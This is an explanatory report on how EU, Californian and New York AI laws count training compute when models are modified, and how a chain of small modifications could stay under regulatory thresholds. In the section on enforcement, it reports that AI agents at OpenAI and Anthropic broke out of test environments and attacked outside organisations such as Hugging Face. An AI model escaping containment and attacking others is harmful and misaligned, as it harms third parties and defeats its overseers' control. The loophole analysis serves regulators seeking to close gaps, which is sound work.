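# Preventing developers from avoiding AI regulation by splitting model changes into small steps

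## Why changing a model can change its legal status

Some laws on artificial intelligence base a developer's duties on how much computation goes into a model. If the total passes a fixed number of operations, the developer must test the model, secure it and report on it; otherwise the developer has far fewer duties, or none. The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) works this way for its strictest duties. Companies and their customers usually keep training a model after it is first built, so regulators need a way to decide when a changed model legally counts as a different one, and who is then responsible for it. One way is to measure the computation used for each change. But someone could then avoid the duties attached to a large change by splitting it into several steps, each small enough to stay under the threshold, a tactic familiar from tax and merger control.

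### What a model is and how people change it

The AI models these laws cover each consist of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and an architecture that determines how a computer combines those numbers with an input to produce an output. Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers find good weights by training the model. During training, a program repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error (the "loss"), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

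Pre-training is the first long training run, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in text, usually from trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both take existing weights and produce new ones. The new file can have exactly the same size and layout as the old one, so nobody can tell from its size how much work went into the change.

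Who can change a model depends on who holds its weights. If a developer releases the weights openly, anyone with suitable hardware can download them, train the model further and publish the result, which others can then modify in turn. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers fine-tune the model only through a paid service, if at all. A change can therefore come from the original developer or from a downstream modifier, meaning someone else who changes the model and does not act on the original developer's behalf.

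### Counting the work

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train or modify a model. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for operations per second, which is a measure of speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

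For a language model there is a standard estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

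By this estimate, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about what 33,000 A100 chips could do in a week at peak speed. Real chips run below peak speed, so the developer would need more of them or more time. If a customer then fine-tunes all the weights on another billion tokens, the same formula gives 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/15,000 of the original training compute.

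The estimate is rough. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, N should count only the parameters used. The formula also underestimates the compute used in reinforcement learning, because it leaves out the compute the model needs to generate the attempts that are scored.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different kinds of task) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model above would fall about a third short of that threshold. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reporting above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

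Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, give two main reasons for regulating models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. First, large training runs are so expensive that developers plan them in detail and know the approximate compute before they start. Regulators can therefore impose duties before a model exists, when its capabilities can't yet be tested. Second, compute roughly tracks capability, though it is harmless in itself. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and a model's loss, and models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks.

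Heim and Koessler also list some practical advantages of compute thresholds. Compute is easy to calculate, and a cloud company could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. A threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, though they admit that these figures assume an optimistic price for rented chips and exclude staff costs.

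They also argue that compute is hard to game. A developer can tune a model to do badly on a particular benchmark and lose little, but training with less compute, using the same methods, produces a weaker model. This seems right about using less compute, but it doesn't apply to splitting. A developer that divides one large modification into five performs all the same operations and ends up with much the same model. Only the records differ, and whether that matters depends on how the rule adds up the compute from separate modifications.

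The main known weakness of compute is that it measures risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is tight. Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms make it cruder, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability while the statutory threshold stays the same. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a threshold only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and would base developers' safety obligations on evaluations of the models themselves.

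Their recommendation for modifications is more contentious. They would count only pre-training compute, even though by the estimates they cite, later training and other enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in compute would. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, that fine-tuning hardly alters the total, and that developers fine-tune so often that measuring every version again would be "extremely burdensome". They found that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the pre-training compute and at most about 14%, except for a small robotics model at about 200%. Those figures are from 2024, and leading developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

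By contrast, Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, which explains how to read the threshold, counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the cumulative compute total, along with pre-training, when these activities are meant to enhance the model before deployment. The EU's approach looks better suited to the problem of splitting, because if only pre-training counts, no series of fine-tuning steps can push a model over the threshold, however long it runs. Heim and Koessler would cover that gap by having developers repeat capability evaluations periodically, and whenever enhanced versions amount to a new model family, while exempting minor variations. Exempting any one minor variation is sensible, but this leaves open how many of them add up to a major one. Their concern about burden is still serious, and it applies to any rule that makes developers keep a running total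 of small changes.

### What a change of status costs

In the EU, modifying a model can change legal status in two ways. First, whoever modifies the model can become a provider, which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Most companies that fine-tune somebody else's model do not become providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company becomes one only in exceptional circumstances, when the modification takes more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Second, a modification can turn an ordinary general-purpose model into a systemic-risk model.

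Becoming an ordinary provider brings mostly paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the provider must document certain information and supply it to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. This is routine for a large laboratory but may be harder for a ten-person company that has adapted an open model, particularly if the original developer has disclosed little about its training data.

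The provider of a systemic-risk model must do all of that and also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack. The risks include help in causing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control. Besides filing documents, the provider needs people who can test the model for dangerous abilities for as long as it stays on the market. Some of the duties are also hard to meet when a model's weights are open, because the developer cannot patch or retrieve the copies other people have made.

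These duties all apply as soon as a developer crosses the threshold. A developer just below it and another just above it may have built nearly identical models, but only the second needs an evaluation programme. Any such threshold gives developers near it a reason to care how the authorities measure. Even a developer acting in good faith may notice that two smaller updates would avoid the duties that one big update would trigger.

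### Enforcement so far

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It exercises these powers through its AI Office. According to EUbusiness, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Whether an updated model is still the old one may therefore also decide which deadline applies.

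The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a modifier that earns €20 million a year and turns out to have been a provider could in principle face a fine of three-quarters of its annual revenue. Refusing to answer a request for information can itself lead to a fine, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*,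 took this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. More than 30 providers received them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), though the Commission has not published the full list. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes a change of tone from a "very cooperative" period before August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties.

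Since then the Commission has turned to particular incidents. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies requests about this in October and asked for more detail in November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that report and the Commission's reply that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. There is already a dispute over whether the Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and they happened during testing. None of these reported steps concerns the status of a modified model, so the rules on modification have not yet been applied in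 a contested case.

They also depend heavily on what developers choose to report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which The Future Society and other civil-society groups pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, including those about compute. A downstream modifier that stays below the threshold is even harder to check, because it is not a provider and has no declaration to make. It could modify a model, stop short of the threshold, and start again from the result some months later. It could describe every step truthfully even if the steps added up to a large change.

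## What current AI laws count when a model is modified

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It approved the text in July 2025 and adopted the final version, C(2025) 7719, that November. Its online FAQ still gave the same rule for modifiers in April 2026, and no revision seems to have appeared since.

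The guidelines use two separate calculations. The first compares the compute used for a modification with the compute used for the original model, and helps decide whether the modifier becomes a provider. The second adds up all the compute behind a model to determine whether it exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The EU rules have a gap because a modification can push a model past this threshold and still be too small to make the modifier a provider.

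### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality (the range of tasks it can do), capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission took the idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after an overhaul meant to change its original performance, purpose or type.

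A company planning a training run can't easily tell in advance whether the result will be significantly different from the original model. The European Commission therefore added a criterion that the company can calculate. Under this one-third criterion, a modifier counts as a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the guidelines, exceeding a third is only an indication of significant change, but the Commission's FAQ presents it as what makes the modifier a provider. If a modifier stops just below a third, the Commission could still argue under the guidelines that the change was significant, but the modifier could cite the FAQ in reply.

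The Commission chose a fraction over a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. By the standard estimate, retraining all N parameters of a model on M tokens takes 6 × N × M FLOP, and the original training on D tokens took 6 × N × D. The ratio is M / D, regardless of the model's size. A modifier therefore meets the criterion roughly when it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

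Without citing experiments, the Commission bases the one-third threshold on its expectation that a modification of this size will noticeably change the model and use a significant amount of new data, which matters for the copyright duties. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission also considers that its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a modification would change the risks.

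Many developers keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include fallback values for modifiers who cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modifier uses a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Otherwise the modifier uses about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the Commission's indicative minimum of 10^23 for a general-purpose model.

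Each fallback is about the lowest value that a third of the original compute could normally have for a model of that class, so the rule is stricter for modifiers who don't know the original compute. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP before meeting the criterion. A modifier who doesn't know it and can't estimate it can use only 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about one-ninetieth as much. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to estimate the original compute from published parameter and token counts.

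A new provider's duties depend on the original model. If it was an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's documentation need only describe the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need only cover the data it added. If it was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model is one too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties.

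All these rules refer to "the modification", in the singular. The guidelines contain no rule for a modifier who changes the same model more than once. This leaves unclear whether a second change is counted separately or added to the first, and whether "the original model" then means the model the modifier first obtained or the one it had already modified.

### The original provider's running total

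When a provider keeps training its own model, however, the European Commission treats the large pre-training run and all later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf as the lifecycle of a single model, both before and after release. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout. For a systemic-risk model, it must also assess and reduce the risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions.

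Compute also accumulates over the model's lifecycle. Before pre-training starts, the provider should estimate the model's cumulative compute. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider should still monitor actual and expected use for the rest of the lifecycle. Once the total passes the threshold, or the provider learns that it will, the provider has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If a provider releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds three updates of 5 × 10^23 each, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 with the third update, so splitting the work does not keep the model below the threshold.

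The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. A provider might argue that training after release doesn't count, because Recital 111 of the Act refers to activities that enhance the model "prior to deployment", but the recital only lists what the total "includes". The Commission's reading also seems better to me in practice, because if only work before release counted, a provider could release an early version and do the rest of the training afterwards.

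It can be unclear who modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's paid service. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor. If it attributes the change to the developer, the compute counts toward the developer's running total.

### What goes into the total

For cumulative training compute, the European Commission asks providers to include:

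- all compute that directly updates the model's parameters, at whatever stage of training;
- the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including discarded data (if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count);
- the compute behind any existing weights the developer used, whether it merged or averaged several models or started from the weights of one.

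Under the last of these rules, a developer who becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model must count the compute that went into the original weights toward the new model's total.

Providers may leave out:

- the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one;
- the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning;
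- the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learned from them;
- repeated calculation of intermediate results to save memory.

Most of these exclusions spare developers from counting work that is hard to trace or adds little. But a distilled model can acquire much of its parent model's ability, even though the parent's training compute isn't counted in the new model's total.

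The full list applies only to systemic-risk models and to deciding whether a model is one. For other models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. A company modifying an ordinary model can therefore apparently leave data generation out of the one-third calculation, even if it used more compute to generate the data than to train on it.

Estimates may also be fairly loose. The provider can choose its own method as long as, in its best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have taken anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The uncertainty is greater for the one-third criterion, because it compares two estimates. A modifier might report 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP on top of an original model reported at 9 × 10^24, a ratio of 28%. If the true figures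 were 3.25 × 10^24 and 6.3 × 10^24, each 30% away from the reported value, the true ratio would be about 52%. Providers must document their methods, assumptions and uncertainties, so the margin doesn't permit them to choose a figure they believe to be wrong. It would still be hard for the Commission to prove that a modifier reporting 28% had passed a third.

### The combined test that the Commission dropped

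In April 2025 the European Commission's AI Office published a draft of the rules for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*. The draft would have covered more modifiers than the July text, and the two differ in several ways relevant to splitting.

| Question | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute indicates a general-purpose model? | More than 10^22 FLOP | More than 10^23 FLOP |
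| When does a modifier become an ordinary provider? | Modification above about 3 × 10^21 FLOP | Modification above a third of the original model's compute |
| When does the modifier of a systemic-risk model take on systemic-risk duties? | Modification above about 3 × 10^24 FLOP | Modification above a third of the original model's compute |
| When does the modifier of a smaller model take on systemic-risk duties? | Original plus modification above 10^25 FLOP | No separate test |
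| When do the original provider's own changes create a new model? | After another large pre-training run, or a modification above a third of the relevant threshold | Later development remains part of the same model |

For large models, the July rules are far more lenient towards modifiers than the draft. If the original model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a modifier would have become a provider at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP under the draft. Under the July rules, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 700 times as high.

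The July text is stricter than the draft for original providers in one way. Under the draft, a provider could have kept each update too small to count as a distinct model, so that it counted as another version of the existing one. A new version might still have required a new risk assessment, but the provider would have had some reason to split a large change into small updates. The Commission removed that reason by treating all later development as part of one model.

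The dropped test in the fourth row applied when the original model was below the systemic-risk threshold and the modification took the combined compute above it. The modifier also had to know the original compute, or reasonably be expected to know it. The European Commission explained that without the test, nobody would have assessed the systemic risks of such a model. The original provider would have had no duty to do so, because its model was below the threshold at release.

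The July text leaves this case open. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the systemic-risk threshold. But the modifier used only 22% of the original compute, less than the one-third (3 × 10^24) that would indicate it is a provider. The original provider did not make the change, though it would have had to notify the Commission if it had done the same training itself.

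For a single modification, this gap affects a fairly narrow range of models. If the original model used compute B and the modification used M, the total passes the threshold when B + M is more than 10^25, and the modifier stays within the criterion when M is no more than B / 3. Both can be true only if B is above 7.5 × 10^24. Repeated modifications could widen the range considerably if the count restarts with each one.

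The combined test would also have dealt with repeated modifications. Cumulative compute includes the compute used to produce reused weights, so each step would have started from a higher total. Whoever took the model past 10^25 would have had systemic-risk duties, however small their step, provided they knew or should have known the total so far.

That may also be the best argument against the test. A company that spent 10^22 FLOP fine-tuning a model trained with 9.995 × 10^24 would have passed the threshold by adding 0.1%. It would have needed a full systemic-risk assessment for a model nearly identical to one that had needed none. The Commission gives no reason in the July guidelines for dropping the test, but this is a plausible one. A rule could have avoided this by also requiring the modifier's own compute, totaled across all its changes, to exceed a minimum.

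### Whether the Commission could still act

The significant-change test might cover the modifier in the example without any change to the guidelines. The one-third criterion is only an indication, and a change in systemic risk is one of the three kinds of change that count. The Commission could argue that moving a model past the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk is a significant change in itself, especially when nobody has assessed the result.

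I think the modifier would have the stronger argument if compute were the only evidence. The test concerns how much the model changed, and adding 22% to its training compute may not change it much. The Commission also considered a rule for this case and left it out, and it tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers only if they add more than a third. The Commission's argument would be much stronger if it had evaluation results showing that the modified model could do something dangerous that the original could not. To get those results, it would have to find out about the model and test it.

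The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, even if the model has not passed 10^25 FLOP. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that the model matches the leading ones in ability or impact. This helps against splitting because the Commission can assess the finished model, however many steps produced it.

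But a designated model still needs a provider to carry out the duties, and it isn't clear who that would be if the modifier's change was not significant under the guidelines. The Commission would probably have to establish that the modifier was a provider before designation had much effect. The systemic-risk duties also begin only when the provider learns of the designation. A provider that passes 10^25 and fails to notify the Commission, however, has those duties from the moment it passed and can be fined for the failure. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

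The Commission can therefore still apply the rules to a model like the one in the example, but only if it finds the model and makes a case about it. The combined test would have put the responsibility on the modifier from the start. Since the test was in the draft guidelines, the Commission could presumably restore it by revising the guidelines, without an amendment to the Act.

### California and New York

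California's first attempt to regulate modified models was SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists the fine-tuning threshold without the $10 million condition, which legislators seem to have added later.

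The bill still applied to a covered model after a smaller amount of fine-tuning. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, explained that under the July 2024 version, the fine-tuned copy remained a "derivative" of the covered model. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a covered model or a derivative if there was an unreasonable risk that it could cause or enable critical harm. Someone who split a large fine-tuning run into small ones might have avoided creating a new covered model, but the result would still have been a regulated derivative. The weakness was that the fine-tuning rule applied only if the starting model was already covered.

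California then passed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law has no separate threshold for fine-tuning. Its text (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose model) trained using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

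This is an aggregation rule, which adds separate acts together before comparing them with a threshold. It has no time limit and no minimum size for a fine-tuning run, so splitting fine-tuning into smaller runs does not help a developer stay under the threshold. For example, a developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it a hundred times, using 2 × 10^23 operations each time, has used 1.1 × 10^26 in total and has a frontier model.

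SB 53 is less clear when another company does the fine-tuning. It places its duties on a "frontier developer", defined as a person who trained a frontier model or began to, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. Suppose a company takes another developer's open model, trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and adds 2 × 10^25. The total is above the 10^26 threshold, but the company could argue that it is not a frontier developer because it used only a fifth of the threshold itself. The state could reply that the total expressly includes the original training run, whoever carried it out. The words "has used" seem to favour the company. If so, California's law has a gap much like the EU's, but at ten times the compute.

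For models above the threshold, SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. They must also publish the criteria they use to decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The statute doesn't set an amount of compute that makes a modification substantial, or specify which earlier version the developer should use for comparison. A large developer could therefore release many modest updates, judge each one insubstantial by its own criteria, and publish no new report. Outsiders could still read the criteria and see how much discretion they give the developer.

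California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's law closely. The governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original definition covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, and any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the cost condition and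 the distillation clause and adopted California's definition almost word for word.

Deleting the cost condition brings more models under the law. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, so a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold and still spent too little to be covered. Deleting the distillation clause, however, excludes models that learn from a frontier model's outputs but use little compute of their own, and those may be very capable.

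The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, also defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If two companies agreed to divide a large modification between them, the state could try to treat them as one developer and add up their compute. California's SB 53 has no equivalent in its definitions. But both states let large developers set their own criteria for when a modified model needs a new report.

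Congress has not passed a law that counts modifications towards a federal compute threshold. The law firm Davis Polk says the RAISE Act counts later training in the same way as California's law. The firm also says it is unclear how federal policy will affect the two states' laws.

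## How a series of small changes stays under a threshold

A chain is a series of modifications, each starting from the result of the one before. How far a chain can go without making anyone a provider depends on the reference version, which is the version of the model a regulator compares each step with. Under the EU guidelines, the reference version is "the original model". If someone modifies an already modified model, this could mean either the version they started from or the model at the beginning of the chain.

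### The arithmetic of a chain

A developer could start with a base model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, and change it in steps that each use exactly one-third of the reference version's compute. No step would meet the one-third criterion, because it requires more than a third.

If the reference version is the one immediately before, the permitted step grows along with the model. The first modifier can use 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which brings the total to 1.33 × 10^24. The next can use a third of that total, or 4.4 × 10^23. Each step multiplies the total by 4/3, so after n steps it is:

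T = 10^24 × (4/3)^n

After eight steps the total is 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, and the ninth step brings it to 1.33 × 10^25. The eighth step alone uses 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times as much as it took to train the base model.

If the regulator instead compares every step with the first base model, each modifier can use 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, regardless of how many came before. The chain's total compute grows more slowly, reaching exactly 10^25 FLOP after 27 steps and passing it on the 28th. The total still has no upper limit, because the regulator looks at each step separately.

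If a rule counts the compute from all the steps together, the second step crosses the threshold of one-third of the base model's compute, because it brings the total to two-thirds.

| How the regulator measures a step | Largest permitted second step | Total after eight steps | Step that passes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, against the version before it | 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP | Ninth |
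| Alone, against the first base model | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.67 × 10^24 FLOP | 28th |
| Together with earlier steps, against the first base model | None | Criterion met at step two | Criterion met at step two |

The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction of training compute because the same modification takes more compute on a bigger model. This reasoning favours the first base model as the reference version, since the number of parameters usually stays the same along a chain. Only the amount of past training grows, which is no reason to let later modifiers use more compute. Another reason to use the base model is that the intermediate versions have no provider of their own if every modifier stays within a third. The main argument for using the version immediately before is practical, since a modifier may know little about what happened earlier in the chain.

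A chain of modifications can also take a model past 10^25 FLOP, where the Act presumes systemic risk, without the one-third criterion indicating that any of the modifiers is a provider. This is possible if the regulator compares each step with the version before, because each modifier then adds only a third of that version's compute. A single modification within the criterion can pass 10^25 FLOP only from a base above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but a chain can start from any base. It takes three steps from 5 × 10^24 FLOP, nine from 10^24 and seventeen from 10^23.

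Chains of small modifications also matter for models already above the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission's view is that the provider of such a model can't reasonably foresee the effects of a modification that uses more than a third of the model's training compute, which implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones. But three successive modifications, each adding a third of the compute of the model it modifies, multiply the total compute by almost 2.4. The original provider's assessment is unlikely to cover a model that has changed that much.

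### Would a lower threshold help?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposed a threshold of 15% for American rules. It describes a developer that has a Model A below the regulatory compute threshold and wants a more capable model. Training a new Model B from scratch would exceed that threshold, so the developer fine-tunes Model A on general-purpose data instead. The fine-tuning compute is below the threshold by itself but above it when added to the compute from the original training. Executive Order 14110, which was still in force when the paper was written, didn't make clear whether the fine-tuning counted.

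Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want regulators to count all fine-tuning. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. At the end of 2024, the Hugging Face platform listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. So they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model.

Their data came from the Chinchilla paper of 2022, a study of scaling laws. They put the standard deviation of the loss at about 1%, so an improvement of about 2% would be statistically significant. In the scaling law they used, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. To reduce the loss to 98% of its earlier value, a developer must multiply the compute by:

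0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%. They recommended counting fine-tuning toward the threshold only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute "in one instance or in the aggregate". They also suggested requiring developers to report when they pass 15%.

Counting modifications "in the aggregate" does more to prevent splitting than lowering the percentage does. If a regulator compared each 15% step only with the version before it, a chain starting at 10^24 FLOP would still pass 10^25, but on the seventeenth step instead of the ninth. If the regulator added the steps together, sixteen modifications of 1% would exceed 15%. But the recommendation doesn't specify whose fine-tuning counts toward the total or how far back to count.

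The evidence for the 15% figure is fairly thin. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure this. They apply a law about pre-training to fine-tuning, which usually involves narrower data, and a detectable fall in loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model has become more dangerous. They also cite the training method UL2R as an exception, because it can greatly improve performance using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The 15% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of when more general training makes a measurable difference, but it doesn't show that smaller amounts are harmless.

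One argument for a 15% threshold is that it would spare small organisations, because 15% of a 10^26 FLOP training run costs more than $15 million. This wouldn't be true at the scale of the EU rules, where 15% of a 10^24 FLOP run would cost about $150,000 at the same price, which many start-ups could afford.

Under the same scaling law, one step of a third would lower the loss by roughly 4%, and eight such steps would lower it by roughly 29%. These figures assume that the later training is as useful as more pre-training would have been, so they are probably upper estimates for most real chains.

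### Who might take the steps

In the simplest chain, one company downloads an open model, trains it further, releases the result, and later trains that again. The Commission would add up all this training if the company were the model's original provider, but it has no such rule for a downstream modifier. It also doesn't define where one modification ends and the next begins. A company that did five training runs in a row and released only the final model would have trouble presenting them as five modifications. It would have a better argument if it had sold each version for several months before starting the next.

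Several connected companies could also take turns modifying a model. Hiring contractors shouldn't help them much, because a company that has a model developed on its behalf and then places it on the market is the provider. For a model developed by a consortium, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The guidelines contain no comparable rule for sister companies that each modify a model in their own name. If one company adds a third to the base model's compute and another adds a third to the result, the final model has 78% more compute than the base model, but neither company has added more than a third to the compute of the version it received.

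Unconnected developers can form a chain of modifications without meaning to. One publishes a modified open model, another improves it, and others continue from there. If each modification adds 1% to the total compute so far, which is typical of fine-tuning, it would take 232 successive modifications to bring a model trained with 10^24 FLOP past 10^25 FLOP, so developers are unlikely to do this by accident. But if the base model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven modifications would be enough.

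Later developers in such a chain may not know the total training compute. Under the guidelines, an open-source licence can let people redistribute modified versions on proprietary terms, so part of the history may be secret. Modifiers who can neither find out nor estimate the total must use the fallback value, which is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary model. Getting from 10^24 past 10^25 FLOP would take 271 steps of that size. The fallback slows a chain of poorly informed modifiers considerably, but it doesn't add their steps together either.

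An original provider can't use any of these chains to keep its own model's compute below 10^25, because its running total never restarts. The dates on which the rules apply may still give it a reason to keep modifying an old model.

### Old models with a later deadline

Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have a later compliance deadline of 2 August 2027. The European Commission says this deadline covers them "throughout their entire lifecycle", so it also applies to any changes the original provider makes after the large pre-training run.

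Suppose a provider released a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in June 2025 and added 5 × 10^24 in 2026. The total would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the provider could apparently wait until August 2027 to take on the systemic-risk duties. If it had instead trained a new model from scratch with the same total compute and released it on the same day in 2026, those duties would have applied immediately.

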